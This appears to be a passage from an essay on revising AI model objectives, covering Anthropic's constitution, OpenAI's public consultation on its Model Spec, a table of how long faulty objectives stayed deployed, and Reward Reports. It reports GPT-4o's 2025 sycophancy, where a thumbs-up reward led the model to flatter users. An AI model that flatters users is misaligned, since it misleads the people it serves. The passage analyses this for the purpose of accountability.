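Anthropic published its equivalent, a constitution, in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude models had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. The replacement is 84 pages long and is written primarily for Claude itself, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. The new constitution explains the reasons for its values and keeps only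 a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank responses. When a model ranks responses by how well they fit a document, editing the document can change the reward without new human comparisons. But the effect of an edit depends on how the ranking model applies the new wording, which its writers may not foresee.

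### Asking the public

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Participants, who didn't read OpenAI's Model Spec, each ranked four possible responses to between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by the Spec.

The participants and the ranking model agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure may overstate how well the Spec reflects the participants' preferences, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data. That training might explain some of the agreement, regardless of the Spec's text.

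OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a model proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher recognised, for example, that participants would want the model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, reading responses by hand isn't feasible with a million participants.

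Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some in the September 2025 revision, and postponed or rejected others. They had reasons for not simply following the participants, who had judged each response in isolation. Someone might approve of a political message without considering what would happen if the model wrote millions of them. However, OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

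*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) compared two Claude models, one trained on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on, and the other on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well on language and mathematics. This was a research experiment and did not change the product, but it tested the revised objective directly against the one it would replace, a comparison that accounts of deployed systems usually lack.

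### How long faults last

The published cases do give some idea of how long a bad objective can stay in use.

| Fault | Time in use before the remedy | How people found it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | 4 days from first release to the start of the rollback | Users' reactions and internal monitoring |
| A fault in an update to OpenAI's o4-mini, 2025 | Less than a week | An automated monitor detected more content flags |
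| Goblins, 2025–26 | About 4 months from GPT-5.1's release to Nerdy's retirement | A researcher asked for a count of two words |
| Facebook's weight on angry reactions, 2017–20 | About 3 years | Internal data analysis |

People responded fastest when users could see the fault or a monitor was already looking for it. The harm at Facebook was spread thinly across a huge number of feeds, and staff had been raising concerns long before the company cut the weight to zero, so years can pass between noticing a fault and acting on it. The list is also biased towards faults that somebody found and a company or newspaper then described, so it cannot show how long unnoticed faults last.

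It is harder to tell what would have happened without the revisions. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model from all users, which left no comparison group. Users might have tired of the flattery and pressed thumbs-down, which could eventually have corrected the reward, or they might have come to depend on the flattery. Companies could learn more by keeping a small group of users on the old objective, but that would be hard to justify when they think it is harmful.

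### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, the type of document that contains the highway controller's changelog, to make such changes easier to examine. Most existing documentation describes a trained model at one moment, but designers update a Reward Report with each change to the system, adding a changelog entry and revising their earlier assumptions. The report records what the system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, who the system affects, how those people can object, and which failures the designers expect. It also lists the events that should trigger a review. Gilbert and colleagues wrote examples for the highway controller, a film recommender and a game-playing program.

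For the April 2025 update, such a report would have listed the thumbs-up signal, its weight, and the risk that users reward agreement. It could also have named a measure of sycophancy and the level at which OpenAI would withdraw the update. Writing that entry might have made someone notice that no such measure existed. Instead, users got a release note dated 25 April that described "subtle changes" to make the model more proactive. OpenAI later conceded that its notes had said too little.

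Such a report depends on the company's honesty, and companies have commercial reasons to keep reward weights secret. Users could also exploit a published formula, as publishers did with Facebook's. An independent auditor could avoid both problems by reviewing a confidential version.

OpenAI keeps a public changelog for the Model Spec, and in February 2025 it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would publish new versions in an open repository. Mowshowitz used this record to find that OpenAI had moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Nobody outside the company could have found the thumbs-up signal from the changelog, because it covers the text of the Spec and not the rewards used in training.
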